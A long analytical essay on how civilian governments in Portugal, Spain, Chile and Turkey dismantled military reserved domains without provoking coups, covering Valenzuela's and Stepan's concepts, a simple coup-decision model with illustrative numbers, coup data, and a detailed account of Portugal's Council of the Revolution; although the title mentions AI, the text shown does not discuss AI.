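# How civilian governments dismantled military reserved domains without provoking coups, and what transfers to functions ceded to AI

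## What military reserved domains are, and what the four countries started with

A military reserved domain is an area of policy that elected officials formally govern but the armed forces control in practice. Such domains are common in countries that have recently left dictatorship. From 1974 onward, dozens of authoritarian governments gave way to elected ones in what political scientists call the third wave of democracy. In many of these countries, officers left government but kept control of their own budgets, courts and promotions, and sometimes seats on a high council of state.

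Portugal, Spain, Chile and Turkey all started with some version of these reserved domains, and no coup unseated the governments that changed them. Portuguese officers overthrew a four-decade dictatorship in April 1974 and secured a place for themselves in the 1976 constitution. In Spain, General Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, oversaw a legal transition to free elections in June 1977. General Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since the 1973 coup, lost a plebiscite in 1988 and handed the presidency to Patricio Aylwin in March 1990. Turkey had held competitive elections since 1950, but its armed forces took power in 1960 and 1980 and forced governments out in 1971 and 1997. The Turkish case here begins in 1999, when the European Union accepted the country as a candidate for membership.

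Success of this kind is the less common outcome. Kuehn (2016), in *Institutionalising Civilian Control of the Military in New Democracies*, counted Portugal and Spain among third-wave countries that had reached a considerable degree of civilian control by 2010, along with Hungary, Poland, Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay. In most new democracies in Asia, Africa and Latin America, he found, officers still dominated defence policy or kept the whole government under their supervision.

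### Domains, tutelage and prerogatives

The standard vocabulary comes from the sociologist J. Samuel Valenzuela's *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (1990), a working paper that became a book chapter in 1992. Valenzuela asked what would have to disappear before a new democracy could count as secure. Two of his answers concern unelected bodies that limit what an elected government can do.

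One is tutelary power, a broad and vaguely defined right of an unelected body to supervise or veto elected government. Courts and auditors also check governments, but against written law and for stated purposes, whereas tutelary power has no clear limits. Valenzuela's main example is Portugal's Council of the Revolution, an officer-dominated body that the 1976 constitution (which he dates to 1974, the year of the revolution) placed beside the elected institutions. Its powers included striking down laws as unconstitutional. Tutelage can also exist without any institution, as when officers call themselves the permanent part of the state, entitled to interpret the national interest with more authority than governments that come and go.

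A reserved domain is a particular subject taken out of the control of elected officials. Chile's military budget in 1990 is a clear case. The armed forces drew a large part of their income automatically from copper sales, the total could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms, and ministers had no say in how the officers spent it. The law kept civilians out in Chile, but elsewhere the barrier may be an unwritten understanding.

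Many ordinary democracies also keep elected politicians away from certain decisions, and Valenzuela's own example is the United States Federal Reserve. On his account, a reserved domain differs from an independent central bank in how it came about and what sustains it. Politicians created the central bank's independence through a bargain they had the authority to make. A reserved domain is imposed on elected officials, who want control of the subject but stay away because someone has threatened, openly or by hints, to bring back authoritarian rule.

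A prerogative is one specific right held by the military, such as choosing its own commanders, and a reserved domain is made up of prerogatives. Chile's budget domain, for instance, combined rights to the copper money, to a minimum sum and to spend without review, and a government could in principle win back one of these without the others. Linz and Stepan (1996), in *Toward Consolidated Democracies*, called reserved domains and prerogatives an "interlocking set", which fits because one prerogative often protects another.

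### Why a quiet military proves little

Alfred Stepan, a political scientist who studied the Brazilian armed forces, showed in *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988) that the amount of trouble officers make is a poor measure of civilian control. He listed eleven military prerogatives, among them officers' places in the cabinet and their roles in intelligence, the police and the courts. He measured these separately from contestation, meaning open dispute between the officers and the elected government over matters such as trials for past abuses, the reorganisation of the services, or money.

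Military prerogatives and contestation can each be high or low, which gives four situations. When both are low, civilians are in control. When both are high, the elected government is in a nearly impossible position. When officers have few prerogatives but protest loudly, their own position is weak because they have little left to protest with. Stepan called the fourth situation, many prerogatives and hardly any contestation, unequal civilian accommodation. It looks peaceful from outside, but perhaps only because no minister has touched anything the officers care about.

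Valenzuela also argues that a string of elected governments can serve out their terms simply because their leaders are careful never to challenge the people who escape democratic accountability. He cites Guatemala under President Vinicio Cerezo in the late 1980s. Diamint, in *The Military*, reports the political scientist Wendy Hunter's finding that civilians and officers in Argentina, Brazil and Chile tacitly agreed to stay out of each other's affairs. Diamint worries that such a bargain makes it possible for the military to return to politics and excuses civilian politicians from their responsibility for defence.

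Counting coups is also a poor way to measure civilian control. Croissant, Kuehn and colleagues named this habit in *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*. For Kuehn, civilian control requires that civilians be able to decide every relevant political matter, hand tasks to the military and take them back, and monitor how the military carries them out. A country may go decades without a coup and meet none of these conditions.

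In the review essay *The Armed Forces and Politics*, Pion-Berlin judged Stepan's scheme better than its rivals but complained that it leaves out the steps political leaders could take to improve their position. The four country cases are useful largely because they supply those steps.

### Five areas of control

Croissant and colleagues also divided civilian control into five areas, so that an observer can say where it exists and where it is missing:

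- Elite recruitment: who may hold political office and how they get there, including whether officers occupy reserved seats or can veto candidates.
- Public policy: everything the state decides outside security, from the budget to schools and the economy.
- Internal security: policing, domestic intelligence, counter-insurgency, and the use of troops inside the country.
- National defence: defence strategy, deployments abroad, and war.
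- Military organisation: the size and structure of the services, their equipment, training and doctrine, and the appointment of officers.

A military's control can vary across the list, from no influence over schools to complete authority over its own academies. Control can also vary by degree within an area, and Pion-Berlin (1992), in *Military Autonomy and Emerging Democracies in South America*, devised a way to grade it decision by decision. For senior promotions, military autonomy is high if the services draw up their own list and the president merely ratifies it. It is lower if they must offer at least two names for each post and the senate confirms the president's choice, and lower still if the president can reject names and put forward others.

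Scholars disagree about how much the last area matters. Pion-Berlin separates defensive autonomy, in which officers protect their professional life from party politicians, from offensive autonomy, in which they seek control over decisions that belong to the government. He regards the defensive kind as normal and even helpful, since politicians who meddle in promotions have often split armies along party lines. Valenzuela, by contrast, argues that officers who run their own budget, training and intelligence have an independent base from which to question everything else, and that civilian opponents of the government will sooner or later seek their help. Still, both would let officers run a staff course, and neither would accept a commander whom the president cannot dismiss. The hard cases lie in between, such as doctrine and the curriculum of the academies.

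### The starting positions

The table shows five kinds of prerogative in each country at the start of its story. The constitutions of Portugal (1976), Chile (1980, amended in 1989) and Turkey (1982) contain most of the prerogatives listed for those countries. Spain did not adopt its democratic constitution until 1978, so its entries come from ordinary statutes and custom.

| | Portugal, 1976 | Spain, 1977 | Chile, 1990 | Turkey, 1999 |
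|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the commanders | President (a general) with the Council of the Revolution | Cabinet in law; seniority and the services' own councils in practice | President, from the five most senior officers; Pinochet kept the army until 1998 | President, on the cabinet's proposal; seniority in practice |
| Who legislated on military matters | Council of the Revolution | Parliament in law; ministries run by officers prepared the texts | Congress, within statutes left by Pinochet's government | Parliament in law; general staff dominant in practice |
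| Which council or seats gave officers a political voice | Council of the Revolution | No veto council; officers held the military ministries | Four of eight seats on the National Security Council; four retired chiefs in the senate | Five of ten seats on the National Security Council |
| Who tried soldiers | Military courts | Military courts, which also tried some civilians | Military courts, which also tried civilians; amnesty law of 1978 | Military courts, which also tried some civilians |
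| How each right was protected from amendment | No revision before the second legislature (1980), then two thirds of parliament | No special protection | Two-thirds votes, with appointed senators able to block them | Three fifths of parliament and a referendum, or two thirds |

Portugal's officers had concentrated their rights in a single body, the Council of the Revolution, whose decrees on military matters had the same force as acts of the elected parliament. The Council fills two rows of the table by itself and shares a third. In Spain, by contrast, little in the law limited a determined government's control of the armed forces, and there was no council to abolish. The obstacle was the officer corps, which Valenzuela describes as almost the only part of Spanish society that still held strongly to Franco's cause after the transition, although Franco's regime had not itself been a military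 one.

Chile's officers had the most thorough legal protection. The constitution made the armed forces guarantors of the institutional order without specifying how they were to do it. They also had the National Security Council and the copper money. Nine appointed senators and an electoral system built to favour the right together gave Pinochet's civilian allies a senate majority, so reformers needed votes from the people the arrangement served. Turkey's National Security Council was formally advisory, but the constitution obliged the cabinet to give priority to its recommendations. A serving general ran its secretariat, and the chief of the general staff answered to the prime minister, not the defence minister. Turkish officers' influence depended less on written bans than Chilean officers' did, and more on the positions they held.

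Part of the variation follows from how each dictatorship ended. Linz and Stepan argue in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* that a military is best placed to leave office on its own terms, and to impose reserved domains on the next government, when its hierarchy is intact and the opponents pushing it out are weak. Chile fits this pattern well, as does Turkey, where the generals who took power in 1980 had a new constitution written before they held elections in 1983. Portugal fits badly. Its dictatorship collapsed, which Valenzuela expects to leave a new government with few inherited constraints, but the officers who brought it down were among the new rulers and were the first to shape the new order.

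### When a domain is gone

A lack of open conflict is weak evidence that officers have lost a domain. An observer can conclude that they have if the law has changed, civilians have used their new power against the military's wishes, and the military has obeyed.

The legal condition is stricter than Valenzuela's. He accepts that an offending clause may become a dead letter, but a general can still cite an unused clause to make demands on elected governments. In a speech in August 1989, Pinochet presented the guarantor clause as one of the constitution's main innovations. He then listed many policies that future governments would have to follow to respect the constitution's "spirit" as well as its letter, including leaving the 1978 amnesty for officers untouched.

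Changing the text is not enough either. Valenzuela says that in Argentina under President Raúl Alfonsín, statutes prescribed the army's subordination but the army did not submit. This is why the test requires civilians to have used their authority against resistance. Appointing the general the high command already wanted does not show that a minister can overrule it. Valenzuela thought that new democracies become secure through confrontations that set precedents, most of them over practical matters such as a budget cut or a prosecution. Each dispute also bears on whether officers can still keep civilians out the next time.

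Officers obey an order when it takes effect, even if they complain. For example, the general retires, the unit moves, or the court hands over the file. Putting down a revolt is weaker evidence of obedience, because it shows only that the rebels lost. Alfonsín's government survived several military uprisings, but Valenzuela judged that Argentines still regarded a coup as possible afterwards.

The test has two problems. First, it is inconclusive when civilians and officers agree, because a government that never asks for control may be content or may be afraid. Valenzuela doubts that an outsider can tell which, and in that case the domain's status is unknown. Second, the test can become an all-or-nothing threshold. Pion-Berlin distrusts such thresholds because governments usually increase their control through a series of well-chosen moves and seldom meet every condition at once. Applying the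 test to one prerogative at a time, row by row in the table, avoids most of the second problem. It also allows for reversals, since a government can lose in a later dispute what it won in an earlier one.

In December 1989 Chile's president-elect, Aylwin, asked Pinochet to give up command of the army for the good of the country. Pinochet refused. The constitution let him stay for eight more years, and Aylwin had no power to remove him.

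## Why removing a reserved domain can provoke a coup

Even a government with the legal authority to remove a reserved domain may hesitate, because officers who dislike the reform can respond by seizing power. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) quotes the political scientist Eric Nordlinger's 1977 judgment that most coups are at least partly about the military's corporate interests, such as its budget and autonomy. A reserved domain consists largely of such interests, so removing it gives officers a motive for a coup. Whether they act on it depends on what else they stand to gain or lose.

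### A rule for when officers intervene

Suppose officers compare two options, seizing power and living with the reform. They intervene if

p·W − (1 − p)·L > A

Here p is the chance that a coup succeeds, W is the value to the officers of ruling, L is what they lose if the coup fails (dismissal, prison, perhaps execution), and A is the value of everything the reform leaves them, including pay, careers, remaining prerogatives and sometimes freedom from prosecution. The left-hand side is the average result of attempting a coup.

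The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how the rule works.

| Situation | p | W | L | A | Value of intervening | Officers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.7 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 49 − 18 = 31 | Intervene |
| Officers split | 0.5 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 35 − 30 = 5 | Accept |
| Foreign penalty on a junta | 0.7 | 45 | 60 | 20 | 31.5 − 18 = 13.5 | Accept |
| Some privileges guaranteed | 0.7 | 70 | 60 | 35 | 49 − 18 = 31 | Accept |

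In the starting case, a coup is worth 31 to the officers and obedience 20, so they intervene. In each of the other rows, changing one number is enough to prevent the coup.

A government splits the officers when it wins over enough of them that the rest cannot count on the army acting together. The split does not have to be even. If the other numbers stay the same, a coup stops being worthwhile once p falls below (A + L) / (W + L), or about 0.62.

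A foreign penalty, such as the loss of an alliance or a trade agreement, reduces W because it falls on a junta that has already won. Guarantees make obedience more attractive but leave the coup worth 31, so the danger returns if they lapse.

Threats of punishment deter weak conspiracies much better than strong ones, because plotters suffer L only if they fail. These officers expect to fail three times in ten, so harsher punishment does little to deter them. L would have to rise from 60 to about 97 before they backed down.

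### Why a small first cut can be dangerous

Even a small first reform can provoke a coup, because officers also consider what the government will do next. Suppose the government removes one minor prerogative, which leaves the officers with an A of 40, well above the 31 that a coup is worth to them. They would accept this cut if they expected it to be the last. But if they expect the government to return and push A down to 20, and they weigh the two periods equally, accepting reform is worth only 30 on average, so they stage a coup now.

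This is a preventive coup, one that officers launch because they expect to be weaker later. If their chance of success would still be 0.7 after the first cut, they would do better to wait. They would receive 40 in the first period and stage a coup worth 31 to them when the second cut came, for an average of 35.5. Striking early makes sense only if the first cut also lowers their chance of success later, in this example to below about 0.63. A pay cut is therefore less likely to provoke an early coup than an equally unwelcome reform that lets the minister replace commanders. If the government survives the second kind of reform, however, its later steps become much safer.

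If the government could credibly promise to stop after the first cut, both sides would gain, since the government would have its reform and the officers would keep 40. But the officers have no reason to believe the promise, because once they are weaker, this government or the next can easily break it. Economists call this a commitment problem.

Acemoglu and colleagues build a formal model around it. A new democracy inherits a large army that the old elite built to repress the population. The government cannot reform the army immediately, but it can do so one period later. Since it has no other use for the army, it will then disband it, and the soldiers will earn what ordinary workers earn. The soldiers know this, so the only thing the government can offer them is pay now. To prevent a coup, that pay, w, must satisfy

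w ≥ [β / (1 − β)] · γ · (m − a)

where γ is the chance that a coup succeeds, m is a soldier's pay per period under military rule, a is an ordinary worker's income per period in the democracy, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is how much people value income one period later compared with income today. The soldiers would lose the gap m − a in every future period, and w has to make up for all of it at once.

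Suppose, again with invented numbers, that β is 0.9, m is 20 and a is 10. If a coup has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the government must pay each soldier 18. If the chance is even, it must pay 45. The government can raise at most 20 per soldier, because m is what a junta would hand out if it taxed as heavily as possible and spent everything on the army. It can therefore buy off the weaker army but not the stronger one. In the model, voters always prefer to pay when they can afford it, so coups happen only when the required pay is too high. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that informal understandings between the two sides do not solve the problem.

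Natural resources make a coup more tempting because a junta can seize the income from them. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a democracy, which also has this income, cannot use it to fully offset the temptation. This matters for a copper exporter like Chile.

Several of the model's assumptions make coups more tempting than they usually are. A successful junta rules forever, plotters who fail lose only that period's pay, and soldiers who obey the government are certain to lose their profession. Portugal, Spain, Chile and Turkey all meant to keep their armies, so their officers had less to fear from reform than the soldiers in the model. But those officers also had to judge whether the government would keep its promises.

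### What makes the promise easier to believe

A credible guarantee sets a minimum on what officers will have later. In the two-period example, a minimum of 25 instead of 20 raises the average value of accepting to 32.5, and the officers don't attempt a coup. A government can make the guarantee credible by writing it into a constitution that is hard to amend, but this creates a new protected right that it will have to remove one day.

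The government's need for an army can also make its promises credible. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a foreign threat to their model, the democracy cannot disband the army until the threat has passed, so soldiers can count on their pay for longer. With the same invented numbers and no threat, the government can prevent a coup only if γ is at most 0.22. If there is a threat with a one-in-ten chance of ending each period, the limit rises to 0.42. The political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter suggested in 1986 that a stronger army makes a new democracy less likely to survive. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that their result implies the opposite can be true when the country needs its army for defence.

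Uncertainty about later steps can also make a coup less likely, but only when the doubt is about whether reform will continue. If the officers think there is an even chance that the second cut never comes, the later period is worth 30 to them and accepting is worth 35 overall. If they are sure of a second cut but think it is equally likely to leave them with 20 or end in prosecution (worth 0, say), they expect only 10 later and 25 overall, which makes them more likely to attempt a coup than officers who know exactly what they will lose.

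Rewards that grow with time also raise the later value. If new equipment, foreign training or better pensions increase it from 20 to 30, accepting is again worth 35. Officers have to trust that these rewards will arrive on schedule too, which is easier when a foreign institution pays for them and would stop after a coup. The prospect of losing that funding lowers W as well.

Officers also differ in how much they care about the future. A general close to retirement who gives the present 60 per cent of the weight values accepting the reform at 32 and lets it pass, but a young colonel who weighs the present and the future equally does not let it pass.

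### What the data on coups show

Researchers cannot observe A or W, but they can measure things that ought to affect them. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, studied 151 countries from 1962 to 2008. His coup data came from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which recorded 457 attempts, 227 of them successful. He estimated the chance of an attempt in a given year separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is useful because officers may be willing to act but unable to, or the reverse.

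Armies were less willing to attempt coups when they were better funded. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of military spending per soldier reduced the yearly chance of an attempt from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Powell raises the concern that spending could also backfire, since a better-equipped army should be better at seizing power. The dissertation has little evidence of this. Armies with more armoured vehicles per soldier attempted fewer coups, and their attempts were not significantly more likely to succeed.

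Powell also studied rival armed forces, such as paramilitary units that a ruler builds up as a counterweight to the army. These did not significantly reduce coup attempts, but they cut the success rate from 69 to 36 per cent when he compared countries at the same two percentiles. This fits the rule poorly, because a lower p should also discourage attempts. Officers may misjudge their odds, or rulers may build rival forces mainly where they already fear a coup, which would hide any deterrent effect.

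Powell (2017) later cited a group of studies as showing that rival forces make coups less likely. He included his own 2012 work, so "less likely" seems to refer to successful coups and should not be taken as evidence about attempts.

Purges did not reliably protect governments from coups in the 2012 results. Powell argues that removing suspect groups may make the army more loyal, but that it also creates grievances that can set off a coup. In Mauritania in 2008, for instance, officers seized power after the heads of every branch of the armed forces were dismissed.

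None of this directly tests whether removing a prerogative provokes a coup. Powell explains that the press tends to report pay cuts and forced retirements when a coup follows and to ignore them otherwise, so there is no reliable record of the cases in which officers complained but did not attempt a coup. He uses military spending as a substitute measure. His sample also mixes dictatorships with democracies, and dictators carried out much of what he calls coup-proofing.

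Other results in this field deserve similar caution. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups in about three million versions of a statistical model. According to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, researchers have now tried around 100 factors without agreeing on which ones matter.

### Coups as coordination

So far the officers have been treated as one person with one estimate of p. In practice each commander has to guess what the others will do, and p depends on those guesses. In the starting case an officer joins if he thinks the coup has more than a 62 per cent chance of success. With the same army, grievances and weapons, the coup is almost certain to succeed if every officer puts the chance at 65 per cent, because they all join, and it collapses if they all put it at 60 per cent, because nobody does.

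The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup is a coordination game, in which each player wants to end up on the same side as the rest. He drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, and found that coups tend to succeed when the plotters can convince other units that they are already in control. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, facts that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. An announcement on national radio can create common knowledge in a way that a hundred private telephone calls may not.

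If Singh is right, a reforming government can avoid a coup as long as each officer doubts that the others will join one, even if it never convinces most of them that the reform is good. Open defiance by one general early on would therefore be a serious matter, and early open obedience would be very valuable.

Coups by lower-ranking officers fail more often, which Singh takes as support for his argument because junior plotters find it harder to make success look certain. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* disputes this reading and argues that in one of Singh's examples the soldiers' loyalty mattered more than the plotters' messages. Both explanations could be true, since an officer who believes his colleagues are loyal will also expect a coup to fail.

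### Four things civilians can do

Harold Trinkunas, who studied how elected governments in Latin America gained control of their armies, sorts the options into four strategies, which act on different terms of the rule. Appeasement raises A by giving officers money, equipment or autonomy. Monitoring, through intelligence services or a ministry with its own experts, lowers p by exposing plots early. Divide and conquer also lowers p, by setting services or factions against each other. Sanctioning raises L by punishing disobedience with dismissal or trial, but it can also lower A if officers who have not plotted start to fear that they will be punished next.

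None of the four changes W much, because making the country unpleasant for a junta to govern is mostly up to others, such as unions that would strike or foreign governments that would cut off aid.

Timing limits a government's choice of strategy. In *Crafting Civilian Control in Emerging Democracies*, Trinkunas (2018, first printed in 2000) argues that elected officials can gain the most leverage over the military during transitions to democracy, when they can build institutions that shift power permanently. That leverage fades if the government waits, but rushing shows officers what is coming, which worsens the commitment problem.

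His example of partial success is Venezuela, where civilians established only weak control after the 1958 transition, but enough for the regime to survive two coup attempts in 1992.

In his later book, Trinkunas adds a second requirement, capacity, meaning political leaders, institutions and trained civilians who work only on defence. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Crafting Civilian Control of the Military in Venezuela* objects that every Venezuelan government he covers lacked capacity. He therefore has no Venezuelan case of effective oversight, or of appeasement combined with effective monitoring, and has to rely on his short treatment of Argentina, Chile and Spain. The criticism seems fair, and it means his account is stronger on how governments survive than on how they come to run defence policy.

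Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela made it hard for officers to act together, but it did not put elected officials in charge of the military. It used appeasement, monitoring, and divide and conquer. The Loop's *Trump's strategy for Venezuela must include civil-military relations* counts 2,118 promotions to general or admiral since 2013 and reports that 1.3 per cent of personnel held those ranks, compared with 0.1 per cent in Brazil. Maduro also had a counterintelligence agency watching the officers and a militia of 200,000 to 300,000 people as a counterweight.

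### What the rule leaves out

Officers have options short of a coup. Hunter, in *State and Soldier in Latin America*, considers a full return to military rule less likely than repeated rebellion of the kind Argentina saw under Alfonsín. A rebellion risks less than a coup and may win back a single prerogative, so officers may rebel even when, under the rule, they would accept reform. They may also bluff. A minister who cannot see p or A has to guess whether a general's complaint is a real warning, and the general has an incentive to make it sound like one.

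The rule's largest omission is what officers believe about duty and legitimacy. Some will not plot, whatever they stand to gain, because they think soldiers must obey elected governments, while others will act against terrible odds because they think the nation is in danger and that saving it is their job. One could include these beliefs by counting a clear conscience as part of A, or a rescued nation as part of W, but the values could then be adjusted to explain any coup after the event, and the rule would predict nothing.

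Beliefs about legitimacy also affect the odds, since an officer who thinks a coup is wrong may refuse to join, and plotters have to allow for that. A successful coup may weaken this inhibition in later officers. Powell reports that countries with a recent coup are more likely to see another attempt, which fits that explanation, although lasting poverty or a weak state could produce the same pattern.

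## Portugal: separating the Council of the Revolution from the troops, then abolishing it

Portugal was a poor prospect for civilian control in 1976 if one coup makes the next more likely. Middle-ranking officers of the Armed Forces Movement had overthrown the dictatorship in April 1974. General António de Spínola, president for a few months after that coup, took part in a failed one in March 1975. The movement responded by creating the Council of the Revolution and pushing the country further left. By November revolutionary units held Lisbon and the south, and Portugal was close to civil war. Moderate officers defeated them on 25 November in an operation commanded by Lieutenant-Colonel António Ramalho Eanes.

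President Eanes had spent six years cutting the Council of the Revolution's ties to the troops by the time parliament abolished it in 1982. No military unit came out to defend it.

### The pact of February 1976

The Council owed its constitutional position to two pacts between the officers and the political parties. The parties signed the first under duress in April 1975. A month earlier, most of the officers at a meeting of the movement had wanted to cancel or postpone the election of a constituent assembly, and the parties accepted a Council with authority over the president and the government to save the election. Some officers then campaigned for blank ballots, but only about 7 per cent of ballots were blank or spoiled, and parties that favoured a pluralist democracy won 72 per cent.

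After November 1975 the leaders of the two largest parties threatened to leave the government unless the officers revised the pact. *A pacted transition?* (Castaño 2024) reconstructs the bargaining from the Council's archive. The officers' first proposal included a veto over the choice of prime minister. Mário Soares, the Socialist leader, called the proposal unacceptable, and Francisco Sá Carneiro, who led the Popular Democrats, to the right of the Socialists, said it amounted to a military dictatorship with a liberal façade. The Council then gave up that veto, shortened the list of subjects on which it could block legislation, and passed some powers to the president. The officers also accepted a directly elected president and the end of the Armed Forces Movement's assembly.

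They still kept a great deal. The two sides signed on 26 February 1976, and the constituent assembly copied the text into the April constitution almost word for word. The Council had three main powers:

- It alone could legislate on the organisation, functioning and discipline of the armed forces, and approve military treaties.
- It decided whether laws were constitutional, either before the president signed them or afterwards.
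- It advised the president, who had to consult it before appointing a prime minister.

The president chaired the Council. Its other members were the chief and deputy chief of the general staff, the heads of the three services, fourteen other officers, and the prime minister if he was an officer. The constitution left the services to choose the fourteen but did not say how. The officers who already held those seats stayed on, as Vasco Rato points out in *As Forças Armadas e a Democracia Portuguesa, 1974-1982* (2000), and this hurt their standing with colleagues who thought the Council unrepresentative.

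Gómez Fortes, in *El 2.º Pacto MFA-Partidos Políticos*, describes both pacts as attempts by the military to limit what an elected assembly could decide. But the second pact also provided a way to undo it. The first parliament would last four years, and the second could revise the constitution by a two-thirds majority. Rato describes the subjects the officers protected as reserved domains that nobody could alter during the first parliament.

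The clause set the earliest date at which parliament could abolish the Council, but no deadline for doing so. Unless two thirds of the deputies voted to abolish it, the officers would remain on the Council.

### Taking the troops away

Several councillors also commanded troops. Pedro Pezarat Correia, who sat on the Council and led the southern military region, later wrote that these regional commands were the source of the Council's political strength. Rato describes this as the potential for blackmail. A politician who opposed the Council in early 1976 had to consider that some of its members could move soldiers, whatever its constitutional powers.

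Eanes won the presidency in June 1976 with 61.6 per cent of the vote and the backing of three of the four largest parties. Before announcing his candidacy, he had made sure that he would also become chief of the general staff and have a decisive say in who succeeded him as head of the army. The Council appointed him to the staff post on 14 July, the day he took office as president. Military critics objected, including Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, one of the defeated candidates, who said that a man with so many offices could become a dictator.

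On 11 August Eanes told the Council that its members could no longer also hold a military command. He said this would stabilise the armed forces and protect the Council from criticism. According to Castaño's *The military and democratic consolidation*, the rule affected five of the eighteen councillors. Two kept their commands and left the Council. The other three kept their seats, and the Council let one of them, Vasco Lourenço, also keep command of the Lisbon military region on the ground that a councillor should hold that post. Two weeks earlier, a councillor had proposed promoting the councillors who led military regions to general as a show of strength.

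Eanes brought two draft decrees to the same meeting. Decree-Law 668/76 gave the service chiefs the leading part in choosing replacements for councillors who left. Under Decree-Law 669/76, the president would appoint the chief of the general staff and, on that chief's proposal, the service heads, after hearing the Council in both cases. Since Eanes was both president and chief of the general staff, he now both proposed and appointed the service heads. The Council, which had been the main body in choosing commanders, could only give an opinion.

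The reform gave the councillors a motive for a preventive coup, because it would leave them weaker in the future, but they also had reasons to accept it. The Council lost its regional commands, except Lisbon, and its leading role in choosing the service chiefs. But the councillors kept their seats, legislative powers and constitutional veto, which no parliament could change before 1980. President Eanes, who asked them to give way, was one of the victors of November 1975, and he had a popular mandate and formal command of the forces they would have needed for a coup. The councillors also disagreed about the Council's purpose. Some wanted it to continue the social transformation the revolution had begun, while the service chiefs mostly wanted officers back under the ordinary hierarchy.

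The Lisbon exception mattered because a coup has to succeed in the capital. It lasted until early 1978, when Vasco Rocha Vieira, whom Eanes had made head of the army, threatened to resign unless Lourenço lost his command. Eanes could not give in to a subordinate's ultimatum, but after it he could hardly keep Lourenço either, so he removed both men. In Rato's account, this ended the hierarchy that had come out of the April revolution. Officers who had played no direct part in founding the movement gradually took over in the other regions too.

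In April 1977 the Council approved a new code of military justice and new disciplinary rules, which required everyone in uniform to remain strictly neutral in politics. The rules soon affected the Council's own members. That month Ernesto Melo Antunes, probably its most influential political thinker, told a Hungarian news agency that Portugal could reach the socialist society its constitution promised only through an alliance of left-wing parties and the officers of April 1974. His colleagues objected, and he had to state publicly that he had spoken only for himself.

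Eanes and the service chiefs also gave the army a new role. The colonial wars had shaped it for counter-insurgency in Africa, but with the empire gone, they turned it towards territorial defence and Portugal's NATO obligations, mainly through a new brigade for the alliance. An early plan to cut the army to 26,000 men failed.

### How little the Council did with its military powers

The Council formally governed the armed forces until 1982, but its files suggest that it mostly ratified what others had prepared. Castaño, citing the historian José Medeiros Ferreira, reports that the services made 271 of the 275 proposals for promotion to general and the Council made four. The Council rejected eight of the services' proposals. The general staffs drafted most military legislation and the Council approved it. The service chiefs could also issue orders without submitting them to the Council.

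A low rate of rejection could mean either that the Council had lost control of promotions or that the services put forward only names they expected it to accept, in which case it still influenced who was promoted. The minutes fit the first explanation better. In September 1978 some councillors regretted that the Council could not mediate in the political crisis then under way. In January 1979 one questioned whether it should go on accepting its own "progressive erasing". Castaño calls the Council a gilded cage for the revolutionaries, and many of them seem to have agreed.

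None of this put civilians in charge. The influence the Council lost went to Eanes and the service chiefs, all of them officers, and ministers had no more say over promotions or military law than before. Diogo Freitas do Amaral, the defence minister who later drafted the law that changed this, describes the armed forces as governing and administering themselves completely from 1974 to 1982. By 1980, however, the officers most attached to the Council could no longer order a battalion to defend it.

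### What the Council could still block

The Council's power to strike down laws did not depend on troops, and historians and participants disagree about how the Council used it. Maria Carrilho, in *Da consolidação tutelada ao predomínio civil democrático* (2005), judges that it supervised more than it intervened, and counts only two occasions in six years when it sent a law back to parliament.

In *Forças Armadas em Regime Democrático*, Freitas do Amaral (2000) recalls that the Council repeatedly obstructed the Democratic Alliance governments in which he served. The Alliance was a centre-right coalition that took office after the December 1979 election. It tried three times to open banking and insurance to private firms, and he says the president vetoed the measure each time because of the Council's position. When the government announced that it wanted private television, the Council refused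 at once without giving reasons. He accuses the Council of favouring left-wing governments over right-wing ones.

Freitas do Amaral lists three vetoes on a single subject, while Carrilho counts only two in total. Much of the difference probably comes from what each of them counted. The jurist Armindo Ribeiro Mendes explains in *El Consejo de la Revolución y la Comisión Constitucional* (1988) that the Council reviewed cabinet decrees as well as those passed by parliament. It blocked the banking reform once as a cabinet decree, under Sá Carneiro, and once as a parliamentary decree, under his successor, Francisco Pinto Balsemão. Only the second could go back to parliament, so Carrilho's figure would leave out the first. The remaining veto on Freitas do Amaral's list is unexplained, and Carrilho does not name her two laws, so the counts cannot be fully reconciled.

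The distinction also mattered when the Council found a measure unconstitutional before the president signed it. The president then had to veto the whole text. Parliament could overrule the finding on one of its own laws with a vote of two thirds of the deputies present, but a cabinet had no way to overrule a finding against its decree.

Ribeiro Mendes gives the best evidence on how often the Council used this power. Between 1976 and 1982 the president received about 4,060 measures for signature. The Council started reviews of 35 and the president requested reviews of another 29, so about one measure in sixty was reviewed. The Constitutional Commission, an advisory panel of mostly civilian jurists chaired by Melo Antunes, gave an opinion in each case. It wrote 213 opinions in total on prior and later reviews, and the Council departed from 13 of them. In eight of those 13, the panel had split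 five to four.

Those 13 cases do not look random, though. They include both banking decisions that Ribeiro Mendes describes, in which a majority of the panel had found the reform constitutional. The Council rarely ruled on its own legislation, and it had an interest in the outcome when it did. In 1981 it upheld some of its own military legislation against the panel. One dispute concerned a decree that wound up an old fund for overseas defence, and another concerned trade union rights in military factories. In each, seven members of the panel had voted against the Council's position.

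Freitas do Amaral's charge of political bias is harder to assess. His evidence is that Eanes readily accepted the opening of the banks when a Socialist-led government proposed it after 1982. But before the Council was abolished, Eanes had to veto whatever it found unconstitutional, so the comparison shows little about his preferences, though it does show that the Council had been the obstacle.

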